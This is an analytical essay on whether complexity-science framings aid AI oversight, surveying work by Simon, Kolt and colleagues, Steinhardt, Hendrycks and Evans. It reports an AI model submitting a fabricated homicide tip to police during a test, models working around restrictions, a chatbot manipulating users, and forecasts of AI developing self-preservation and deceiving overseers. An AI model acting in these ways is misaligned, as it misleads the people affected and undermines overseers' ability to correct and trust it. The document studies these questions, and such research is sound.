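# Do complexity-science metaphors help or mislead reasoning about AI oversight?

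## What complexity science says and how its terms reached AI oversight

Complexity science studies systems, such as ecosystems, markets and cities, whose many parts affect one another so strongly that the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from the parts. In the 2020s scientists, lawyers and policy advisers have applied its vocabulary to artificial intelligence. They describe AI as an ecosystem, a network through which failures spread, or a complex adaptive system, and they draw conclusions about AI oversight from these descriptions. AI oversight is the means by which people observe, judge, correct or stop AI systems, whether inside a company or by law. For example, a shop practises AI oversight if it lets a chatbot grant refunds but has a clerk who reads some of the conversations each evening and can switch the chatbot off. Some critics distrust the vocabulary because it leaves out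 the goals that an AI system may pursue, and others because it leaves out the people and companies who built the system.

On July 18, 2026, the developer Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, though the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026)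 reports that the police heard of the tip only in October, from Anthropic, and then found it under spam in the site's records.

A regulator could say that a network failed because of the way its parts were connected: a test program, loose instructions, a live internet connection, a public form and a monitoring system that missed the event for two months. The remedies would then be to cut connections, monitor them better and pass on warnings faster. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic did switch off live internet access for its internal tests. The White House told all AI companies to disclose such incidents and repair the harm, but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no stated penalty for companies that don't comply.

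A regulator could also say that an agent pursued a goal. On this reading, the fault lies in what the model learned to do, and the remedy is to retrain it and test whether the same tendency appears elsewhere. Anthropic took this view too. It classed most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping, and it is changing its training. The false tip fits that label poorly, because no rule prohibited the model from submitting forms. Choosing between the two readings is hard even for those closest to the facts. Anthropic first called some earlier security incidents closer to operational failures, then later traced them to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

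### The basic terms

The usual starting point is *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in which the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system complex if it is "made up of a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". He added that the whole is more than the sum of its parts only in a practical sense, meaning that someone who knows every part and every rule of interaction may still find it hard to infer what the whole will do. In city traffic, for example, each driver's habits are fairly simple, but few people could use them to predict where queues will form.

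In a complex adaptive system, the parts also change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. Drivers do this when they switch routes after hearing a traffic report, and traders in a financial market do it when they revise their strategies in response to prices, news and other traders' moves. *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper by Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani for the economic advisory council of India's prime minister, uses financial markets as its example.

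Emergence occurs when a whole has a pattern or ability that none of its parts has alone and that is hard to derive from them. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Emergence matters for oversight because, as *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) states, harm may arise even though no component is defective and no single decision was wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems that work as their designers intended but interact badly with one another, or with markets and political institutions. If so, an inspector who certifies each system separately can approve all of them and still miss the danger.

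A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or dampens what began there. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls because it picks up its own amplified sound, which is then amplified again, while a thermostat counteracts changes in temperature. Engineers call the strengthening kind positive and the dampening kind negative, regardless of whether the result is desirable. In regulation, a strengthening loop can turn a small gap in the rules into a large failure, and a dampening loop can cancel a reform as people adjust around it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes an online echo chamber as a combination of the two, in which members reinforce one another's beliefs and corrections from outside have little effect.

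In a cascade, the failure of one part causes the next to fail. For example, a power line trips, neighbouring lines take up its current, and they trip too. Tail risk is the chance of a rare outcome, such as a house fire, that is so bad it dominates the total loss. Kolt and colleagues, in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), find both cascades and tail risk in today's AI, along with emergence and feedback.

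### How the terms travelled

These ideas were general from the start. Levin recalls in *The Architect of Complexity* that Simon wrote just as interest was growing in general systems theory, which looked for principles common to physical, biological and social systems. Simon thought one might well expect such different systems to share only trivialities, but he granted that cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, had proved fruitful in many fields. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the ideas through the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that "more is different", and through work by Per Bak and colleagues in 1987 on how abrupt, large-scale change can arise without central control. The ideas then spread from physics to engineered systems and institutions, where people now deploy AI.

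Complexity-science terms entered AI safety partly through teaching. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) classes AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, and warns that interventions in such systems often have unintended side effects. The chapter's reading list draws heavily on systems thinkers such as Donella Meadows and on Richard Cook's essay "How Complex Systems Fail".

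Policy advisers took up the terms at about the same time. Sanyal and his co-authors published their paper in January 2024. In April, *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI* (Pylypuha, 2024) presented a paper from New America, Princeton University and Arizona State University. In the Indian paper, Sanyal and his colleagues move quickly from description to remedies. They want partitions between and within AI systems, like firebreaks in a forest. They also want points at which a human can override an AI system's action or must authorise it, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when an index crosses a threshold. They concede that markets are an imperfect parallel.

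The paper did not become Indian policy on publication. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes it as one of several competing views inside a government whose technology ministry prefers light regulation, and Mint's *CAS Regulations for AI* objected that it overlooks essential features of modern AI. American state governments seem to think even less in terms of systems. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published and found that they mostly list isolated risks, whereas researchers stress how technology and society shape each other.

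### Metaphor, analogy and model

Simon wrote that "metaphor and analogy can be helpful, or they can be misleading", depending on whether the likeness is significant or superficial. A metaphor carries ideas from one field into another. Linguists who follow George Lakoff and Mark Johnson call the two fields the source domain and the target domain, as Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* explains. In "AI is an ecosystem", the source is ecology, and the metaphor carries over competition, mutual dependence, growth and decline. It leaves out that firms own AI systems, answer in court for their conduct and can retrain them, because none of this is true of species in the wild. Somebody who thinks about AI only through this metaphor will notice the ecological features and may never ask about ownership, liability or retraining.

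An analogy sets out a comparison and uses it to explain or predict. For example, one might argue that faults spread between linked AI systems as fire spreads between stands of trees, so gaps between the systems should contain the faults. A model also specifies testable variables and relations.

Simon's own paper contains a metaphor that turns into a model. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Whatever Tempus has half-assembled falls to pieces when he puts it down. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and so on, which makes 111 small assemblies per watch. So far this is a parable about the value of building in stages. Simon then let $p$ be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one part. Tempus finishes a watch that he has begun with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, and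 Hora finishes a group with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. At $p = 0.01$ Tempus succeeds about 44 times in a million attempts and Hora nine times in ten. Simon also estimated that an interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five. Putting these together, he concluded that Tempus needs some 4,000 times as long per watch:

$$\frac{1}{111} \times \frac{100}{5} \times \frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}} \approx 4{,}000$$

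Simon stated his assumptions, so readers can find and correct an error in his calculation, which they couldn't have done with the parable alone. He counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, though nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts. Correcting this roughly halves the ratio, to about 2,000, but doesn't change the lesson. Simon called his assumptions unrealistic when he applied them to biological evolution, told readers not to take the number seriously, and kept only the conclusion that complex forms evolve much faster when stable intermediate forms exist.

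"Firebreak" is likewise only a metaphor in AI until somebody turns it into a model by stating which systems connect, how likely a fault is to cross each connection, and how much a partition lowers that likelihood.

### Where metaphors enter policy

Officials routinely use comparisons. Interviewees in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reasoned about AI governance by analogy to other technologies, institutions and policy fields. The broadest survey of such comparisons, legal scholar Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), collects 55 of them and identifies five points at which they affect policy.

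Metaphors first have an effect during invention. Engineers who thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" kept believing in it after General Motors cancelled its own. Metaphors also influence which academics study a technology, what tools they use, and which of its effects reach the political agenda. When officials frame a policy, the word they use for the technology suggests how to regulate it. Those who call AI a "product" turn to product-safety law, which does little to address risks during development. Finally, judges reason by analogy from older cases. In copyright suits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the programs collage tools, while others likened them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The effect of metaphors has limits. In an experiment that Maas cites, metaphors for crime shifted people's opinions but did not reverse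 them.

Maas lists both "complex adaptive system" and "agent" as accounts of how AI works. People who use the first term attend to unpredictability, emergent effects, critical thresholds and accidents that are normal for the system, while people who use the second attend to incentives, goals and the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you want. "Agent" is therefore also a framing, though Making Science Public found no detailed study of it as a metaphor. The two framings overlap, since Maas also lists harmful interactions among many AI systems under "agent". Framings can also contradict each other. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* points out that "black box" implies a machine nobody can understand, while "organism" implies one whose development and mechanism can be studied.

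Maas argues that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. He asks policymakers to say what a metaphor highlights, what it obscures, what the alternatives were, and which rules and institutions follow from it, because a poor choice can be written into law. American export controls of the 1990s, for example, defined "high-performance computers" by thresholds that made far too little allowance for change in the technology. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adds that terms such as "reward" and "policy" served researchers well while they stayed provisional and confined to one field. The risk grows when a loose term starts to govern what the public expects about responsibility and danger.

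This is good advice for anyone choosing a word to direct attention. It is too lenient for much of the writing on AI and complexity, whose authors also predict how AI will behave and tell governments what to do. Predictions and prescriptions can be wrong. Four questions test them:

1. Does the framing forecast something that its rivals do not? If the Philadelphia tip was a network failure, such incidents should stop when the connections close. If it came from a learned tendency, the tendency should follow the model into new settings. "AI is unpredictable" forecasts very little, because almost any outcome agrees with it.
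2. Does it tell cases apart? Forests, markets and brains all count as complex. A regulator with twenty inspectors needs to know which AI systems to visit first, and a label that fits every one of them is no help.
3. Does it locate goals and responsibility correctly? The source of a harmful act may be a single model, a group of models whose joint behaviour looks purposeful, or a company that wrote careless instructions. Retraining, separation and a fine are remedies for different culprits.
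4. Does it recommend oversight that works? Here the evidence is the record of the remedies themselves, in AI or in the fields that supplied them. A framing may describe a system accurately and offer no lever on it, and a crude one may still point to a good lever: a test model with no internet connection cannot send the police a false tip, whichever description of it is right.

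## The view that AI should be overseen as a complex adaptive system

Regulators usually work out how dangerous an individual product is, such as a car or a medical device, and set rules to match. Some legal scholars and AI researchers think this won't be enough for AI, because they expect the worst harms to come from how AI systems interact with one another, with their users and with the institutions around them. The legal scholars Kolt and Shur-Ofry and the mathematician Cohen, who studies networks, set out this view in detail in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025).

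### Five properties of AI

Kolt and colleagues begin with nonlinear growth. The computing power that developers use to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024, and language datasets have recently tripled each year. Such growth takes regulators by surprise, but it is weak evidence of complexity, because money in a savings account also grows exponentially and its owner can calculate the balance for any future date.

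Unpredictable emergence is better evidence. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error in training falls along a fairly regular curve, but developers can't tell from the curve which tasks the model will be able to do. Kolt and colleagues compare new abilities to water freezing at a certain temperature. They cite OpenAI's o3, which in late 2024 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. Researchers dispute whether such abilities appear suddenly, but failing to foresee them is a problem for regulators either way.

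AI also takes part in feedback loops. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then go into its next predictions. Text that one model writes ends up in the training data of later models, so errors may build up from one generation to the next. Training on AI-written text doesn't always do damage, though. Kolt and colleagues note in their preprint, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, that AI-written data was central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

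Cascades are likely because many companies build their products on the same few large models. A defect in one model can appear in banks, hospitals and law firms at once. The remaining property is susceptibility to catastrophic failure, or tail risk. For example, if AI systems ran the waterworks that cool AI data centres, a fault in the AI systems could spread to the waterworks, or the reverse.

Kolt and colleagues say the risk from an AI system depends most on its level of connection, so a system in a closed environment probably poses less severe risks than one that trades on a stock exchange. This gives an inspector with little time a possible starting point, which is more guidance than the label "complex" offers on its own.

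### Why delay costs more than early action

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, to revise rules as they learn, and to act on incomplete evidence. They base their case for acting early on the Covid-19 pandemic. Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021), in *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, point out that the United Kingdom had 13 confirmed cases on February 24, 2020, 677 two weeks later, and 12,647 two weeks after that. Closing the border in February, along with contact tracing, could have curbed the epidemic. By late March the virus was widespread, and a few more infected travellers would have made almost no difference.

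Courts often ask whether a restriction is proportionate to the harm it prevents. A judge who looks only at present harm will strike down a border closure when 13 people are ill and allow it when 12,647 are, which is the wrong way round. Malcai and Shur-Ofry therefore propose an "inverse proportionality test" for harms that grow exponentially. Under this test, strict measures are easiest to justify at the start, when the harm is least visible, and harder to justify as they become less effective.

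Kolt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that when a risk spreads quickly, the losses from delay often multiply, whereas the losses from early action often only add up. Suppose that a fault in a popular AI bookkeeping tool has hit ten companies, that the number doubles every week, and that each company loses £10,000. An investigation will take eight weeks. If the regulator lets the tool run during the investigation, the fault will reach $10 \times 2^8 = 2{,}560$ companies and cost them £25.6 million. If the regulator suspends the tool immediately, the first ten companies still lose £100,000 in total. If users also lose £100,000 for each week without the tool, the total comes to £900,000. Extending the investigation by a week would add £100,000 to the total with suspension and £25.6 million to the total without it.

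The regulator doesn't yet know whether the fault is real. Let $p$ be the probability that it is. Suspending the tool costs £0.8 million in either case and saves £25.5 million if the fault is real, so it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{0.8}{25.6 - 0.1} \approx 0.03$$

A 4% chance that the fault is real is enough to justify suspension. If the fault reached only ten more companies each week, waiting would cost £0.9 million and suspension would save £0.8 million. The regulator would then have to be certain of the fault to break even. The case for acting on weak evidence therefore depends on how the harm grows.

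Malcai and Shur-Ofry support the pandemic version by comparing two countries that started with about the same number of cases. Greece closed its borders and locked down fully within two weeks, while Spain tightened its rules gradually over four weeks before locking down fully. A month in, Greece had fewer than a hundred new cases a day and Spain had many times more. The countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the argument more than it proves it.

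The evidence is thinner still for AI. Kolt and colleagues don't give a doubling time for any AI failure, and they leave thresholds for particular settings to future work. Early action can also do harm that multiplies. If a government bans a tool that speeds up medical research, each discovery the ban prevents may delay others. Malcai and Shur-Ofry would reserve their test for risks that multiply, spread quickly and threaten a whole system. A regulator would have to show that an AI risk meets these conditions before using the argument.

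Their warning about reassuring evidence applies more widely. A study of over 3,000 people in Oslo in May 2020 found no sign that gyms spread COVID-19, and Israel's parliament later received it as evidence that opening gyms was safe. But Oslo had almost no new cases at the time, so there was little virus to spread. Likewise, a developer who tests a single AI agent in isolation learns little about failures that occur only when thousands of agents are connected.

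### Rules that can change

The call for adaptive governance comes from environmental policy, where it has had mixed results. Officials are supposed to monitor a rule's effects and revise it, while keeping its purpose fixed. Kolt and colleagues find some room for this in existing frameworks. The US standards institute NIST calls its AI risk framework a "living document", and the European Union can amend parts of its AI Act without reopening the whole law. But flexibility also has dangers. An American executive order of October 2023 was easy to modify, and a new president revoked it in January 2025.

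None of these frameworks specifies what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues think this may be an advantage, since detailed rules can't foresee every case. But it fits poorly with their wish for risk thresholds that trigger a timely response, because officials who decide for themselves how much evidence is enough can keep waiting for more. Kolt and colleagues themselves complain that regulators put off decisions until the evidence is complete, and that interested parties exploit this to obstruct regulation.

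They propose setting thresholds by "satisficing", Simon's word for settling on a decision that is good enough. For example, if testers trying to make a model misbehave report interim results that look dangerous, regulators might tighten a safety standard without waiting for the final results. This is workable, and an extra safeguard is usually easy to remove if the final results are reassuring.

People can't read everything that millions of AI systems write, so Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. But they also list AI models that evaluate other AI models among the new feedback loops that could become dangerous. If the overseer and the model share a blind spot, more automated checking won't reveal it.

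Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, rejects risk categories as the basis of regulation because a company whose product counts as high-risk can split it into modules or rename it to escape the rules. Compliance then rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz wants lawmakers to treat each regulation as an intervention in a system that will react to it, and to simulate the likely reactions before passing a law. The warning about loopholes is sensible, but companies would adapt to frequently revised rules too, and every revision gives them another chance to lobby. Paz also admits that "complexity" is often just a "rhetorical label" for difficulty or uncertainty.

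### From national rules to global ones

In the New America paper *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues apply the view to international institutions. They worry that law, which changes in small steps, is not keeping pace with AI. When they wrote, the computing power that developers use for training had doubled about every six months since 2010. They fear that by the time governments take the risks seriously, society may depend on the technology too much to change course.

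LaForge and colleagues recommend a global observatory to track AI incidents and risks, hotlines between rival powers, and shared public centres for computing power and training data. They regard computing power and data as points where a small intervention can change the whole system. They also describe product liability law as a dampening feedback loop, in which a dangerous product leads to lawsuits that push its maker to build a safer one. They therefore oppose any blanket liability shield for AI companies.

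These are reasonable proposals, but few of them depend on complexity science. Governments had hotlines, product liability and public laboratories long before anybody called AI a complex adaptive system. LaForge and colleagues themselves leave open whether complexity thinking can produce specific tools. They also note that policymakers who panic about a new AI ability may write rules that lock in some of its more dangerous aspects, which is a reason to be careful with early action.

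*Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* favours "polycentric" governance, in which several overlapping institutions share decisions. This arrangement can survive a mistake by any one institution, but if failures cascade quickly, institutions that have to consult one another may respond too late.

### Complexity inside a single model

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied the framing to individual AI models. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Steinhardt sees these connections, and the layers they form, as parts that adapt to one another, and concludes that the usual methods of safety engineering will not be enough.

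One such method is modularity, dividing a machine into parts that engineers can test and repair separately. Steinhardt thinks that feedback between the parts makes this almost impossible in a complex adaptive system. The United States government has separate branches, but over time they have adapted to one another and found ways to extend their powers. Another method is redundancy, such as giving an aeroplane a spare engine to make it safer. In a city, however, spare routes make traffic harder to control, because drivers move from a closed street to the next one. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, so a behaviour may continue after a researcher removes one copy.

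Steinhardt also expects complex adaptive systems to develop goals that nobody gave them. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest, though each ant follows simple rules. Organisations founded for a public purpose often end up working to preserve and enlarge themselves. During parts of the Covid-19 pandemic, people took more care when case numbers rose and less when they fell, so society behaved as if its goal were to keep infections steady. Steinhardt infers from such cases that self-preservation and growth are common emergent goals, and that AI systems may acquire them too.

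In 2023 there was little evidence from AI. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to convince a user that the year was 2022 and to persuade a journalist to leave his marriage. Steinhardt accepted that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in neural networks, but he forecast that they would arise and urged developers to prepare. He didn't say when they would arise or how often, so the forecast is hard to test. Anthropic's 2026 report of models that worked around restrictions is consistent with the forecast, but a model that gets past an obstacle to finish its task isn't necessarily trying to preserve itself.

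One of the safety measures that follow from Steinhardt's comparison is for developers to start training with the best oversight they have. A low dose of antibiotics lets some bacteria survive and evolve resistance. Similarly, a model that begins training under careless overseers may learn to deceive them, then gradually get better at it as they improve. If oversight is strong from the start, the model would need to make a large leap to deceive anyone successfully. A critic replied that good oversight won't exist once models are much more capable than their overseers. This objection limits the advice to models that overseers can still judge, but doesn't refute it.

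Steinhardt also wants developers to teach models from early in training to accept being shut down, and to train them to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. Steinhardt says developers should give a model tools and access to the outside world only late in training, avoid loops in which AI rapidly improves itself, and choose not to build some systems, just as biologists choose not to engineer certain viruses. Steinhardt recommends deploying a variety of models so that one can catch another's faults, but concedes that competition among models with different goals could make the whole population more dangerous.

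Researchers can test much of this advice without settling whether a neural network resembles a colony or a government. To test the advice drawn from the analogy with antibiotics, for example, they could train one copy of a model under weak overseers who gradually improve and another under strong overseers from the start, then count how often each copy deceives its overseers.

### Safety as a property of organisations

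Steinhardt credits Dan Hendrycks, who wrote the safety textbook, as an early proponent of this view. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside extended it to the laboratories that build AI and to AI research as a whole. They argue that investigators of accidents in complex systems should stop looking for a single root cause. A disaster may depend on the size of the safety team, pressure from competitors, a missing backup, and a run of false alarms that led people to ignore warnings. The accident researcher Nancy Leveson considers safety culture, an organisation's general attitude to safety, the most important factor to fix.

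Hendrycks and Woodside also think that such factors multiply. A method that makes models safe 95% of the time does little good in a company that uses it on one model in ten. They conclude that researchers should spread their efforts over many approaches instead of all working on the one that looks best. The *Conclusion* to the textbook's chapter on complex systems similarly calls AI safety a "wicked problem" that people have to keep working on, rather than a puzzle they can solve once.

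Hendrycks and Woodside make the stronger claim that complex systems theory predicts problems as well as explaining them. *The Systems Bible*, a 1975 collection of maxims about how systems fail, warned that systems develop their own goals and that the goals of their parts come to displace the original purpose. Decades later, AI researchers began to worry that training a model towards one objective could produce a model that pursues another. The maxims do resemble this worry, but they apply to every bureaucracy, company and computer, so no one can use them to predict which model will develop its own goal, when it will do so, or what the goal will be.

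Hendrycks and Woodside say the main lesson of complexity science is that taking a system apart and studying the pieces isn't enough. One reader objected that scientists often succeed this way. Epidemiologists, for instance, reduce an epidemic to a few equations and run them forward step by step. The argument for early action relies on such a reduction. Malcai and Shur-Ofry think it practically impossible to forecast a pandemic's exact course, but they need to know only that cases double every few days to conclude that governments should act quickly.

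### Does "complex" mean "hard to control"?

A critic called Steinhardt's central claim, that complex systems are hard to control, partly circular. Simon's definition of a complex system already includes the difficulty of inferring the whole from its parts. Anyone who can't work out what a system will do will struggle to control it, so the claim may add little to the definition.

The circle disappears if complexity is defined by structure. The philosopher James Ladyman and the physicist Karoline Wiesner require a large number of interacting parts, no central controller, an exchange with the outside world, and feedback, along with at least one result such as self-organisation. A neural network in training meets these conditions. To decide how to change a connection of strength $w$, the training algorithm works out how the network's error $E$ depends on it:

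$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \delta \, a$$

Here $a$ is the signal that the connection carries forward from one neuron, and $\delta$ is the error signal that comes back from the next. Each connection therefore changes according to only local information, but together these changes reduce the error.

But with this definition the conclusion no longer follows. The network is complex, but its developers steer it very effectively towards a low error by training it. They have trouble steering behaviour that the error doesn't measure, such as a tendency to deceive the people who grade its answers.

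People can also control things they can't predict. No engineer could forecast every draught in an office, but a thermostat keeps the temperature steady by measuring it and responding. Lloyd's *Learning How to Control Complex Systems* starts from the great success of scientists and engineers in solving control problems, and from the growing role of information in their solutions. The inference from "complex" to "hard to control" needs a further premise, such as that nobody can measure what matters, that the system changes faster than people can respond, or that it adapts to defeat its overseers. An AI agent that trades on a stock exchange may meet all of these conditions. A shop's refund chatbot meets few of them if a clerk can read its conversations and correct it the next morning.

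Another weakness of Steinhardt's examples is that most describe a single failed attempt. A city widens a road, more people drive, and the jam returns. But the city can learn from this and try something else, such as charging drivers at rush hour. The same critic noted that Steinhardt never asks how much worse American government might have been without the separation of powers. Adaptive governance relies on repeated attempts getting better results, so someone who believes that attempts to control complex systems always fail has no reason to recommend it.

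People can learn from repeated attempts only if they survive the early ones. A reader of Hendrycks and Woodside objected that safety engineers learned from accidents at plants and factories, but an AI system capable of disempowering humanity might leave nobody to learn from the first accident. The same reader doubted that methods for managing machines and staff would work on a system more intelligent than its managers. Adaptive governance is therefore best suited to failures that are small, visible and reversible. For other failures, its supporters have to rely on acting early or not building the system.

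Steinhardt anticipates a different objection, that neurons are not adaptive agents. Drivers, traders and bacteria respond to their circumstances to serve their own ends, while an artificial neuron only does arithmetic. Steinhardt answers that groups of neurons might still act like agents. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, part of a person's brain seems to maintain a compulsion and even produce excuses for it. The comparison is speculative because human brains have an evolutionary history that artificial networks lack. It also doesn't show how often training would produce such a group.

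Steinhardt's other answer is more convincing. Whatever happens inside the network, the users, companies and other AI systems around it certainly adapt. People invent new prompts to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and writers who grow used to its style may resist a change. But the complex adaptive system is then the model together with its users. A developer who retrains the model once and then stops monitoring it will miss the next trick users discover, so oversight has to continue for as long as the model is in use.

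## The view that AI is becoming a society of many agents

When developers let AI systems hand work to one another, both people and other models adapt to each model. Some researchers call this population of people and models a society and expect it to become more powerful than any single machine. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the most hopeful version of this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. All three belong to a Google research team, and Evans and Agüera y Arcas are also members of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science.

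Evans and his co-authors reject the usual picture of the "singularity", in which one machine improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. In their account, intelligence has grown mainly because groups became larger and better organised. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods than any one person could manage. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the economy, but the system worked anyway. They expect AI to continue this sequence, with billions of people working alongside even more AI agents. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the problem, and combine the results.

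The historical argument is suggestive but has a gap. People in ancient Sumer couldn't enlarge their brains, so their only option was to organise better. AI developers can build a larger model as well as organise many small ones.

### Do reasoning models hold internal debates?

Evans and colleagues also rely on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The research team, which includes Evans and Agüera y Arcas, gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models from the same families. Another AI model then counted signs of conversation in the working, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint or a disagreement. After adjusting for length, the team found that DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points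 more likely than its chat counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of viewpoint.

Kim and colleagues also used the judging model to count the "voices". They first tested it on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it attributed 82% of the text to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how often the model would find several voices in the notes of one person thinking aloud.

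To test cause and effect, the team altered a pattern of activity inside a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The pattern accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They altered it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

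This is good evidence that the pattern affects the answers, not just their style. It is weaker evidence of a debate, because a person working alone who says "Oh, that's wrong" also catches mistakes, and the altered model checked its results much more often. The team estimates that checking and planning account for only about a fifth of the improvement. The rest came from causes they didn't measure, which may or may not be social. Strengthening a random conversational pattern helped much less. It beat strengthening a random non-conversational pattern by about four percentage points.

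Kim and colleagues also trained a small model on the same game, rewarding it only for correct answers in the correct format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and disagreements became more common in its reasoning even though they were not rewarded. Before the reward training, they trained some copies on example dialogues and others on example monologues. Early in the reward training, the dialogue copies reached 38% accuracy and the monologue copies 28%. With a second small model, the dialogue copies later reached 40% and the monologue copies 18%. In the first model, however, a copy trained on neither kind of example eventually caught up with the dialogue copies.

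*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the same working without any voices. It divides the working into phases, in which the model defines the problem, makes a first long attempt, reconsiders it and gives a final answer. It also finds that correct working tends to be shorter than incorrect working, so more back-and-forth isn't always better.

Kim and colleagues leave open whether they have found a simulated group or a single mind imagining one. Evans and colleagues go further and write that the conversation "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. But the experiments that tested causes used small models, mostly on number puzzles. Even if the models do debate, the debate happens inside one system that one company trained and can retrain. If a single model can get the benefits of a group by itself, we have reason to expect powerful single systems, the opposite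 of what Evans and colleagues want to show.

### Overseeing roles as well as models

Developers commonly align a model by having people rate its answers and training it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills these roles. AI agents could likewise have defined roles, with some checking others. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards.

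The auditing proposal is sensible, especially where people can't keep up. Evans and colleagues give the example of a financial regulator who sends staff with spreadsheets to catch trading platforms whose AI systems collude. But the courtroom comparison omits part of what makes courts work. The judge and the lawyers are different people with different employers and reputations to protect, whereas copies of one AI model would probably share blind spots. Courts also depend on the judge's character, since a judge who takes bribes can still follow every procedure correctly. Well-designed roles therefore supplement the training of individual models but can't replace it.

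### Services, tools and networks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task. A translation system might know more physics and history than any person, but its task would end when it delivered the translation. Other services would design and test new services, so AI could improve rapidly without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler concluded that nobody would have a strong practical reason to build a self-improving general agent, because the services could do the same work and developers could test them separately. Drexler also argued that intense training on a bounded task should make a system safer, because anything it does outside the task wastes resources.

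For oversight, Drexler recommends limiting what each service knows and remembers, and having independent systems criticise one another's proposals. Such criticism, like the courtroom proposal, requires systems that really differ. Drexler warns that services might together start to behave like an agent nobody designed, and that criminals could use the services. Demand for general agents seems stronger than Drexler expected. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source platform that Evans and colleagues mention, lets people run multi-purpose agents that stay active on their computers.

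*Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science* by Evans, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi, argues for the claim in its title. Evans and colleagues cite it when they say that AI contains social intelligence that people have already put into external form, as people did earlier with writing and bureaucracy. Calling AI a technology fits awkwardly with calling it a society of agents. A regulator overseeing a technology would ask who uses it and on whom, but one overseeing a society would also have to ask what its members want, because they act for themselves.

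Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind are more worried about what such agents might do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might arise without anyone building it as a single system. For example, one agent could coordinate a financial report while a second searches for news, a third extracts figures from company filings and a fourth analyses the trends. None of them could write the report alone. If such networks covered enough kinds of work, they might amount to an AGI that nobody recognised, because people were testing the agents individually.

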